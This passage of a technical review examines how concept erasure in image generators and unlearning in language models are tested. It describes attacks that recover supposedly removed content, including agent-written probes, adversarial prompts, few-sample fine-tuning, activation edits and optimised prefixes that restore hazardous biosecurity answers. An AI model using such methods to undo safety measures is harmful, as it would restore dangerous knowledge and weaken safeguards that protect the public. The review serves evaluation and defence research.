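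In all 18 comparisons between two methods that erased the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less. However, 11 of those comparisons include SLD, which is easy to rank because it leaks almost as much as an unmodified model. The other seven cover nudity and four objects. A much simpler measure, how far the erasure moved certain weights, ranked 18 of 19 pairs correctly. Unlike that measure, the barrier needs only the erased model and works for SLD, which doesn't change the weights.

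The size of a barrier means little in itself. With more computing time, the search finds easier paths, which lowered UCE's barrier for gas pumps from 286 to 152. That is still about twice ESD's barrier of 75.5 for nudity, yet gas pumps still appeared in 26% of UCE's pictures, while ESD's leak rate for nudity was 9.8%. Zhu claims only that the rankings are reliable. A low barrier shows that the model can produce the concept with little help, but a high one may mean that the search missed an easier path. Zhu also found that some models with high barriers still produced the concept when given adversarial prompts.

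### Tests written by language-model agents

The probes so far come from people who decided in advance what to try. Xue and colleagues built STACE (Stress Testing Agents for Concept Erasure) to choose its own. Each round goes through the same stages:

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis, meaning a strategy that might bring the erased concept back. It draws on summaries of published research and on notes from earlier rounds.
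2. A second language model criticises the proposal for being unoriginal, impractical or vague, and the first revises it.
3. A third writes the code and runs the strategy on the erased model, producing ten pictures.
4. An evaluator checks the pictures for the concept, and a summary of the result goes into the notes for the next round.

This makes STACE an adaptive test. It runs ten rounds for each concept. With $N$ hypotheses, $k$ pictures for each, and $E_{ij}=1$ if the evaluator finds the concept in picture $j$ of hypothesis $i$ (and 0 otherwise), the two success rates are

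$$\text{SIR}_I=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}E_{ij}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SIR}_H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}E_{ij}$$

The image-level rate, $\text{SIR}_I$, is the share of pictures that contain the concept. The hypothesis-level rate, $\text{SIR}_H$, is the share of strategies that produce the concept in at least one of ten pictures, so it is never lower than the image-level rate from the same run.

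Xue and colleagues compared STACE with five other ways of probing models erased with ESD, using 100 pictures per concept for each method. In the first, GPT-5 wrote prompts directly, and in the second, a language model wrote alternative descriptions. The third, Ring-A-Bell, computes prompts close to the concept in the model's numerical space, and it also supplied the adversarial prompts in M-ErasureBench. The fourth, JailFuzzer, uses agents to revise prompts. The fifth was the set of probes from Lu and colleagues.

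| Erased concept | STACE, pictures (%) | Best alternative, pictures (%) | STACE, hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 80 | 95 (JailFuzzer) | 100 |
| Bird | 92 | 92 (Ring-A-Bell) | 90 |
| Dog | 60 | 90 (Ring-A-Bell, alternative descriptions) | 90 |
| Andy Warhol | 40 | 30 (Ring-A-Bell) | 90 |
| Pablo Picasso | 25 | 14 (Lu and colleagues' probes) | 40 |
| Van Gogh | 90 | 57 (Lu and colleagues' probes) | 70 |
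| Mickey Mouse | 20 | 11 (Lu and colleagues' probes) | 20 |
| Superman | 17 | 12 (Lu and colleagues' probes) | 30 |
| Nudity | 67 | 84 (Ring-A-Bell) | 90 |
| Violence | 20 | 69 (JailFuzzer) | 60 |

STACE does best on the three artists and the two characters, ties on birds, and loses on the other four. On violence, four of the five alternatives beat it.

Its overall lead is doubtful. Xue and colleagues say that STACE finds 4.3% more failures than the strongest alternative, Ring-A-Bell. Their printed averages, 51.1% and 45.9%, are 5.2 points apart. But Ring-A-Bell's ten results actually average 48.9%, which cuts the lead to 2.2 points, or 22 pictures in a thousand. (Those 22 pictures are 4.3% of the 511 that STACE found, which may be where the stated figure comes from.)

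Even that lead depends on results that can't all come from one run. STACE found Van Gogh's style in 90% of pictures although only 70% of its hypotheses worked, and for birds the figures are 92% and 90%. Lowering both image-level rates to the highest values that the hypothesis-level rates allow reduces STACE's average to 48.9%, the same as Ring-A-Bell's.

The comparison also doesn't test the claim that adaptive tests find more than standard prompt lists, because it doesn't include a list such as I2P. The closest alternative is the fixed set of probes from Lu and colleagues, which averaged 40.8%. Those probes go well beyond ordinary prompts, so STACE's ten-point lead over them supports its approach better than the comparison with Ring-A-Bell does.

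It isn't clear how much of the success comes from learning between rounds. The first hypothesis worked for eight of the ten concepts in the main setting. Criticism made little difference, with 63% of hypotheses succeeding without it, 68% with two rounds of debate and 62% with three. Learning may matter more for difficult targets such as Superman, which took four rounds.

STACE found fewer failures after stronger erasure. On average, 69% of its hypotheses succeeded after 100 epochs of ESD training, 68% after 200 and 39% after 500. Among the other methods, the average ranged from 34% for MACE to 68% for SPM, which erases concepts with small add-on modules. But some hypotheses failed because STACE's own code didn't run. Only 71% ran on the 500-epoch model and 73% on MACE, compared with 92% on the 200-epoch model and 96% on SPM. Dividing by these shares raises MACE's figure to 47% and the 500-epoch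 figure to 55%. This correction is rough because the published numbers are sometimes inconsistent. For dogs at 500 epochs, half of the hypotheses reportedly succeeded although only 30% ran.

Xue and colleagues write that Superman under MACE was the only case in which every hypothesis failed, but their detailed results also show no successes for Superman or Mickey Mouse under UCE. Ten failed strategies are weak evidence of removal in any of these cases. Only 32.5% of hypotheses worked on SDXL, a larger generator, and this is also weak evidence of removal. Xue and colleagues suggest that concepts were erased more thoroughly from SDXL, but the strategies may have suited the older model better.

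These faults affect the comparison more than the basic finding. In one example, a model meant to have birds erased produced none for the prompt "Bird", but STACE's first strategy got it to produce realistic ones. If the evaluator is right, this refutes the claim that the concept was removed.

### What the detector counts

For nudity, the usual evaluator is NudeNet, a program that marks exposed body parts in a picture and gives each a confidence score. The tester chooses which parts count and the minimum score. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine labels, including feet, armpits and bellies, with a minimum of 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only four labels, all explicit, with a minimum of 0.7.

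The choice of which labels to count can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports NudeNet's detections on I2P by body part. The unmodified model produced 1,042 detections, 680 of them armpits or bellies. After UCE, the total fell to 646, an apparent improvement of 38%. But in the same pictures, detections of exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and the four explicit labels together rose from 286 to 326, an increase of 14%.

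NudeNet also makes outright mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reviewed 1,800 detections by hand and found both false alarms and missed nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet can mistake armour, puppets and blurred shapes for nudity. Under two kinds of attack, NudeNet flagged 19.5% and 30.5% of the erased model's pictures, but a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none in either group. On a labelled set, the stricter check raised no false alarms but missed 4 of 19 explicit pictures, so it could also have missed a few among the erased model's pictures.

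The bias depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a detector catches a share $s$ of the pictures that contain the concept and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true share is $\pi$, the detector reports

$$q=s\pi+f(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

When a model has been perfectly erased, $\pi$ is zero, but the detector still flags a fraction $f$ of its images. False alarms therefore matter most for the best erasure methods and can make complete removal look incomplete. Missed detections are more dangerous because they hide real leaks.

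Zhu applied this correction to the nudity results, assuming that $s$ lies between 90% and 98% and $f$ between 1% and 5%. UCE's leak rate changed little, from 16.4% to a range of 12.3% to 17.3%. RECE's fell from 1.4% to a range of 0% to 0.45%, so all of its apparent leaks could be false alarms. Zhu's main results put RECE's rate at 0.9% or more, but that lower bound accounts only for sampling error.

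Detectors also disagree about pictures from unmodified models. *TEA* (2026) ran a set of adversarial prompts on FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures, while LlavaGuard, which judges the whole picture, rated 11.5% unsafe. The paper suggests that the realistic skin in FLUX's pictures may trigger NudeNet, which detects body parts. It keeps NudeNet for its main results so that they can be compared with earlier work, but this carries the same errors forward. Rankings of methods seem to depend less on the detector than rates do. Zhu rescored the same pictures with two other detectors and got the same order of methods each time, although the detectors often disagreed about individual pictures.

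The rules for deciding whether an image shows a concept are even less settled for other concepts. *GEM* (2026) uses a general-purpose AI model to judge whether a picture shows Pikachu, because no established classifier exists. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts an artist's style as present if it is among a classifier's top ten guesses, but an object such as a church only if it is the top guess. Zhu counts an object as present if it is in the top five.

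Papers can report very different results for the same erasure method. Lu and colleagues found the erased concept in an average of 4.4% of UCE's pictures across 13 concepts. Zhu, with the same base model, found churches in 85.9% and garbage trucks in 76.7%. Both concepts are on Lu and colleagues' list, and those two rates alone would put an average over 13 concepts above 12%. The looser top-five rule may explain part of the difference, and a different strength of erasure or different prompts may explain the rest. Someone who read only one of the papers would think UCE's performance was more settled than it is.

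Detector errors are a particular problem for adaptive tests, because a test that counts each flagged picture as a success can learn to produce pictures that fool the detector. STACE runs this risk because its next hypotheses depend on the evaluator's verdicts. It requires at least 80% confidence from the model that judges most concepts, but sets no minimum for NudeNet.

People can check a sample of the pictures. For *SHIFT* (2026), two annotators judged 120 pictures per concept without knowing whether the modified or the unmodified model had made them. This avoids NudeNet's errors on armour and puppets, but few teams could check thousands of pictures this way. A small sample also leaves the leak rate uncertain. Even if the annotators had found the erased object in none of 120 independent pictures from a modified model, the 95% upper confidence bound on its leak rate would be about 2.5%.

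## Do relearning and extraction tests give a truer answer?

A tester who has a modified model's weights can look for knowledge that the modification only hid. In a relearning test, they train the model a little further and measure how much of the lost performance returns. In an extraction test, they leave the weights unchanged and search for an input, or a change to the activations, that makes the model give the missing answers.

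Suppose a model scored 64% on a set of virology questions before unlearning and 30% afterwards, and a short training run on unrelated text brings its score back to 62%. The text didn't contain the answers, so they must still have been in the weights after unlearning. If the text is about virology, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned some answers from it. In that case, what matters is how quickly the model relearns, because a model that had lost the subject should take about as long to learn it as a model that never knew it.

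The share of the lost performance that returns is

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{relearned}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the same forget questions. If $R$ is 0, nothing came back, and if it is 1, everything did. To find out how much of the gain is new learning, the tester has to give a reference model the same training and subtract its gain. Most of the studies below skip this step. A model that resists relearning may also still hold knowledge that a different training run would bring back, for the same reason that a clean set of answers doesn't prove absence.

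### Recovery from a handful of samples

In an early test of this kind, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions they made, one using NPO and one simply trained to refuse questions about the hazardous subjects (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*). The table gives accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

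| Test | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | Refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After training on 5 forget samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After training on 10 retain samples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With altered activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| With an optimised prefix before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Five samples restored 94% of what RMU had removed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe these samples as retain data, but Łucki and colleagues' table lists them as forget data, which covers the subject RMU was supposed to remove. With retain data, ten samples restored 92%.

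The ten-sample result is the stronger evidence of the two. Training on ten samples of the retain data, which are general biology papers, gave the model about 400 more correct answers about hazardous biology, and ten such samples can't contain that many answers. The model still scored 57.1% on MMLU before the extra training, and MMLU is also multiple-choice, so relearning the test format doesn't explain the gain either.

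For the row on altered activations, Łucki and colleagues worked out how unlearning had shifted the model's activations and cancelled that shift while the model answered. The RMU model then scored slightly higher than the original model. Cancelling the shift didn't change the weights, so the answers were probably still in them.

Li and colleagues had recommended unlearning as better protection than refusals, but in all four recovery tests the RMU model regained a higher score than the model trained to refuse. NPO resisted recovery better in most of the tests, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. Training on 1,000 retain samples fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

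Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers directly from the model's intermediate layers. With RMU, the best layer scored only 31.8%, hardly more than the model scored on the ordinary questions. A tester who used only this method would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger controlled more strictly for the possibility that retraining teaches the model the facts again. They retrained the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that couldn't be inferred from them. For gradient ascent, RMU and training on false facts, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The result applies to facts learned in pretraining and to unlearning runs that left the model's other abilities largely intact.

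### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran the broadest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one published model to make 65. They then tried to bring back the biosecurity knowledge in eleven ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights. This table shows the best version from each method. The MT-Bench score, out of 10, shows whether the model could still write properly.

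| Method | WMDP biosecurity (%) | After best prompt attack (%) | After best tampering attack (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
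| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

The best prompt attack raised the score by an average of 4.5 points and the best tampering attack by 34. Representation rerouting, which best balanced forgetting and general ability, gained only two points under the prompt attacks but 40 under tampering. No fine-tuning run lasted more than 16 training steps, and a single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only tamper attack resistance resisted the attacks, and the model it produced had trouble writing fluent sentences. Some fine-tuning runs used forget data, so part of the gain could be new learning, though one step is very little time to learn a subject.

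The weak results for prompt attacks reflect the attacks as much as the models. Che and colleagues' five prompt attacks raised RMU's score by at most 8 points, whereas a prefix that Łucki and colleagues designed specifically for unlearned models raised it by 24. The base models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a developer who tried the five standard attacks and saw little change would have had no reason to suspect that a better one existed.

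Che and colleagues tested whether tampering can be used to estimate what future prompt attacks will achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. They then tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. In Łucki and colleagues' results, fine-tuning on five samples likewise beat the optimised prefix for all three models.

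Second, they checked whether some attacks predict others. Models that were vulnerable to altered activations, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to be vulnerable to the prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's private attack, although those for pruning and unrelated fine-tuning held up. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack raised the forecast's correlation with the actual outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

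So fine-tuning gives a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks will do, at least on these models. Prompt attacks can still exceed it, as they did on five models in the harder trial, and the 65 models are far from independent, since they all come from one base model and mostly from eight training runs. The estimate can also be well above what prompt attacks achieve. For representation rerouting it is 66%, but no prompt attack got past 28%. The right figure lies somewhere between the two if a company keeps its weights private, but 66% is the relevant figure if it publishes them, since anyone can then fine-tune the model.

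### Ordinary and adversarial questions on TOFU

Testers who can only query a model can't alter it, but they can keep rewording their questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) compared this rewording approach with TOFU's standard score. They had a small Llama model unlearn two of TOFU's invented authors with each of four methods: NPO, RMU, a simplified NPO (SimNPO) and AltPO, which also rewards plausible false answers. A second language model then reworded the 40 forget questions in eight styles and adaptively revised the versions that failed. A third model judged how much of the right answer each response revealed.

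| Method | TOFU forgetting score (p-value) | Leaks with direct questions (%) | Leaks, average of eight styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5 | 84.3 |

Before unlearning, the average over the eight styles was 87.5%. All four methods easily pass TOFU's own measure, but by the judge's measure they barely changed the model.

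Much of the gap must come from the two scores measuring different things, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to adversarial wording. The direct style is close to plain questioning, yet for three of the four methods it produced more leakage than the average. TOFU's score is a p-value for similarity to the reference model, so 0.999 doesn't mean that the model forgot 99.9% of the material. With only 40 questions, the statistical test can easily miss a real difference.

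The leak rates are also too high. The judge counted any response that scored above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak. When one of the team checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the judge gave 0.74 to an answer that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example is SimNPO's answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model never trained on facts about him might well give the same answer, and Gupta and colleagues give no leak rate for a reference model.

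Some of the leaks can't be luck, however. The NPO model reproduced a whole sentence about how the skills of an author's artist father and sociologist mother had shaped his style, and the AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as another author's award. These methods clearly left something behind, although the study can't show how much. (When the team asked the questions in seven other languages, only 3% of responses counted as leaks. That score relied on shared wording, and three of the four languages in non-Latin scripts had no leaks at all, so it may have missed correct answers in those scripts.)

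Other extraction tests on TOFU have found far less. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried seven prompt and activation techniques on unlearned models and scored the answers by how much of the reference wording they contained. Unlearning ten authors with NPO lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.26, and the best technique raised it only to 0.30, recovering 9% of the loss. But for a Llama model trained to refuse questions about 30 famous people from RWKU, an instruction to play an obedient role raised the score from 0.46 to 0.81, slightly above the original model's 0.79.

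Refusal training is easy to undo because it teaches the model when to refuse without removing the facts. The low recovery for NPO could mean that it removed more, or that none of the seven techniques suited it. Gupta and colleagues got much higher figures for NPO, but they used a different model and removed fewer authors. Their judge's scores also closely followed the overlap in wording, so an answer with an overlap of 0.26, which Chen and colleagues would regard as mostly forgotten, could easily have passed the 0.2 threshold and counted as a leak.

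### Can the test teach the answers?

Feng and colleagues raise the most serious objection to this approach, which is that training a model or optimising a prompt before asking the questions may itself supply some of the right answers. A method that had removed the knowledge would then look as if it had failed.

Their argument about prompts starts from a count of bits. The optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues used was 100 tokens long, and each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000. With it, the RMU model answered nearly 55% of roughly 1,300 four-way questions correctly. Picking one option out of four takes two bits, so

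$$1300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1430\ \text{bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100\times\log_2 32000\approx 1500\ \text{bits}$$

The first figure is the amount of information in the correct answers, and the second is the most the prefix could hold. The second is larger, so the prefix could in principle contain an answer key.

A prefix that held the answers to 40% of the questions would be enough to reach 55%, because guessing gets a quarter of the rest right. Storing those answers takes about 1,040 bits rather than 1,430, which strengthens the objection.

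But the bit count shows only that the prefix is large enough to hold the answers. To act as an answer key, the prefix would have to encode hundreds of answers in a form that the model could decode and match to the right questions, and the process that produced the prefix would have to supply those answers. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prefix on just six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. If they also tried 1,000 prefixes and kept the one with the best test score, that choice would add at most another 10 bits. The search did use the original model, which still has the tested knowledge, but only through its behaviour on those six questions. It is therefore very unlikely that this prefix injected the answers.

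But a prefix can also raise a score without containing any answers, by making the model better at multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. A prefix could encode a rule like that in very little space, and the rule could account for much of the rise from 29.9% to 53.9%.

Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biosecurity questions until it overfitted them, then optimised a prefix on that copy using seven of the questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

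They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. It shows that the right prefix can add 14 points to a model that nobody has unlearned, so a similar gain in an unlearned model doesn't prove suppression. The source of the gain is less clear. The prefix might carry answers from the overfitted copy, but it might also have given the ordinary model a shortcut, or helped it use knowledge that it was too small to apply reliably. Optimising a second prefix on the same seven questions with the ordinary model would help to distinguish these explanations. If that prefix produced as large a gain, the copy's memorised answers would not be the cause.

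The evidence against some fine-tuning tests is stronger. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. The invented authors are supposed to be unrelated, so learning about some of them shouldn't help with the rest. Accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly. If the split kept all of an author's questions together, the model can only have learned regularities in how GPT-4 invents authors and how the wrong options are written.

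Phi-1.5 had never been trained on these authors, so its entire gain was new learning. A tester who ran the same procedure on an unlearned model would have mistaken that gain for residual knowledge. A relearning score on TOFU therefore can't be interpreted until someone gives a reference model the same training. This doesn't undermine the result from ten samples of general biology, where the gain was over 30 points and the training text wasn't in question form.

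Recovery also depends on how the model has to answer. Using Łucki and colleagues' prefix, Feng and colleagues found that the RMU model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write out its answer. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern, especially for NPO, where it restored the score on letters but not the score based on the text of the options. Łucki and colleagues had similarly noticed that their prefixes often made the model fluent again while its written answers were wrong. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs written answers, so a score on letters alone can overstate the danger. It is still evidence about what the weights contain, because a model needs some knowledge of the subject to pick the right letter more often than any shortcut allows.

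### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment supplies a comparison that most relearning studies lack, because it kept knowledge out of models from the start rather than removing it after training. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from the full training data, and the others learned from data filtered to remove documents that contained terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on biosecurity questions.

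The team then trained all the models on biology papers from WMDP's forget data. The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Models learn the subject this slowly when they have to learn it rather than recover it, so recovery within 16 steps strongly suggests that the knowledge was only suppressed. Che and colleagues used a different, more capable model, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

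A second test is even more useful because it doesn't teach the models the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology, and the models' biosecurity scores didn't change. When they gave the same training to copies of the unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting, the protection rapidly wore off. Both kinds of model had the same architecture and received the same training text, so the difference must come from what they contained beforehand.

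Results from the filtered models also support Feng and colleagues' concern about shortcuts. When O'Brien and colleagues altered the activations, the filtered models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions about a subject they had never learned. The effect disappeared when the team scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. In another experiment, the team trained models on biology documents it had deliberately filled with errors, which often raised the filtered models' scores on biosecurity questions. Those documents couldn't have taught the models the right answers, so the models had probably become better at spotting what a right answer looks like.

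Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves a model ignorant of it, but the model can still use information given in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biosecurity questions when they were given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. A tester therefore has to keep such passages out of an extraction test, because a model can take the answer from the passage without having known it before.

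### Checking the tests on models with a known answer

Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning and their reading of intermediate layers gave opposite verdicts on the same RMU model. To find out which tests deserve trust, Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birthplace, chosen from 12 cities. Two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, then served as the basis for three kinds of test case:

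- A *present* model learned the birthplaces of 108 people and kept them.
- An *absent* model, the reference model in this study, had the same training without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- A *suppressed* model learned everything and then unlearned the 48 people with NPO, but only its upper layers could change. Its lower layers stayed identical to those of the present model, so the birthplaces were still there.

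The comparisons use a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each test gives every forgotten person a score, such as how often the model names the right city. Let $s$ be the score of a randomly chosen person in the model under study, and $s'$ the score of a randomly chosen person in the absent model. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s>s')+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s=s')$$

A value of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two models. Values near 1 or 0 mean it separates them almost perfectly, with the model under study scoring higher when the value is near 1 and lower when it is near 0.

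Ordinary questions gave an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 for telling the suppressed and absent models apart, and paraphrased questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Absent models from other training runs, which differ only by chance, also scored 0.44 to 0.56 on most measures. So a tester who relied on questions could hardly have told that one model held all 48 birthplaces and the other had never seen them.

Kaleem then tried tests that use more than the model's answers. A linear classifier learns to predict the city from a layer's activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The relearning test trains the model on half of the forgotten people and measures how much it improves on the other half. It compares this with the same model's improvement after training on people it never knew. The last test measures the probability that the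 model gives to the right city. This table shows the AUROC for each test, with both base models in the first column and Qwen3 in the others.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

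All four tests detected the suppressed models, so each can find hidden knowledge, but their results for RMU differed. The linear classifier gave the same result for the RMU model as for one that never learned the birthplaces, yet the RMU model relearned them as readily as the suppressed models did. The logit lens also found traces of them in the middle layers. A developer who stopped when the classifier's accuracy fell to chance would have missed this remaining knowledge.

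Kaleem reports the same disagreement for NPO, but on weaker evidence. The classifier and the relearning test gave almost the same AUROC, around 0.6, and with 48 people chance alone moves the figure by about 0.06. The results diverge only after Kaleem rescales them so that the absent model is 0 and a reference model that holds the facts is 1. NPO then scores 0.01 to 0.11 with a classifier on an earlier layer and 0.70 to 0.84 with relearning. Kaleem acknowledges that this scale is unreliable for relearning, because the models at its two ends may barely differ. The GPT-2 results are a little clearer, with relearning at 0.61 and 0.69 for the two usable NPO runs and classifiers between 0.52 and 0.61.

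The most consistent result is in the bottom row of the table, where every model that had unlearned the birthplaces gave the right city a lower probability than the absent model did. The probability was roughly 2,000 times lower for RMU and over ten billion times lower for NPO. Part of NPO's drop was general damage, since it also lowered the probability of right answers about people the model was never trained on, but the drop was much larger for the forgotten people. A model never trained on these people would have no basis for giving their birthplaces in particular a lower probability. If the other 11 cities remain more probable, someone who can see the probabilities could find the right one by looking for the least likely.

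This test needs only the model's probabilities and a reference model, not access to the weights. It shows that a model has unlearned something, but not quite that anyone could get the answer out of it. The models were very small by current standards, and each fact was a single word. On Qwen3, NPO stayed within Kaleem's limit on general damage in only one of three runs until Kaleem relaxed the limit, and RMU never stayed within it on GPT-2. Real suppression may also look different from a set of frozen lower layers.

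A reference model for hazardous biology is usually hard to obtain, but O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models. Someone could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, run the same four tests on it, and use a filtered model as the reference.

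## Do the tests notice damage to what should remain?

Retain questions are meant to detect damage to knowledge that the model should keep. When the removal target is hazardous knowledge, testers usually take these questions from MMLU, which covers so many subjects that few of its questions are closely related to the target. A model can therefore lose a lot of harmless knowledge related to the target while its MMLU score hardly changes.

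### How an average hides a local loss

Suppose a retain test has 1,000 questions, and 20 of them are close in subject to the removal target. Before unlearning, the model answers 600 correctly, including 16 of those 20. Afterwards it can only guess on the 20 and gets 5 right, but it does as well as before on the rest. Its score falls from 60% to 58.9%. In general, if a share $w$ of the questions lies near the target and accuracy on them falls by $d$ points, then

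$$\text{fall in the overall score}=w\,d$$

which here is 2% of 55, or 1.1 points.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports a real case with almost the same numbers. Its test, WMDP++, adds boundary questions to WMDP. These are harmless questions close in subject to the removal target that the model should still answer. On the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.7% to 57.6%, while accuracy on the biology boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%. If the whole MMLU loss came from questions with an equally large drop, those questions would make up only about 2% of the exam.

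Dilution is only part of the explanation. On MMLU's high-school and college biology questions alone, the same model's score fell only from 72.0% to 69.2%. The boundary questions imitate WMDP's style and technical depth, and RMU reacts strongly to vocabulary, as the swapped answer options showed. So a retain test can be entirely about biology and still miss the damage if it doesn't use the specialist terms.

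### Removal or a broken model?

WMDP++ also tests extraction with an optimised prefix, like the one Łucki and colleagues used, and with two kinds of scripted conversation. This table gives the biology results for all five methods. OrthoGrad, the only new one, adjusts each forgetting step so that it doesn't conflict with what the model learns from retain data.

| Model and method | Forget questions (%) | Strongest extraction test (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU biology (%) | Boundary questions (%) |
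|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unmodified | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| Erasure of language memory | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, unmodified | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
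| Erasure of language memory | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

Diamant and colleagues write that MMLU scores stay largely stable, but that is true of only some rows. NPO lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 16 points, which any tester would notice. RMU on Zephyr is the clearest case of hidden damage.

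On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score about the same on the forget questions (25.0% and 26.1%), but under the strongest extraction test RMU scores 28.1% and SimNPO 60.1%. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU erases far more robustly. The right-hand columns make this doubtful, because the RMU model scores 26% on harmless boundary questions, about what guessing would give, and has lost a third of its MMLU score. It may resist extraction partly because it can no longer answer questions of this sort.

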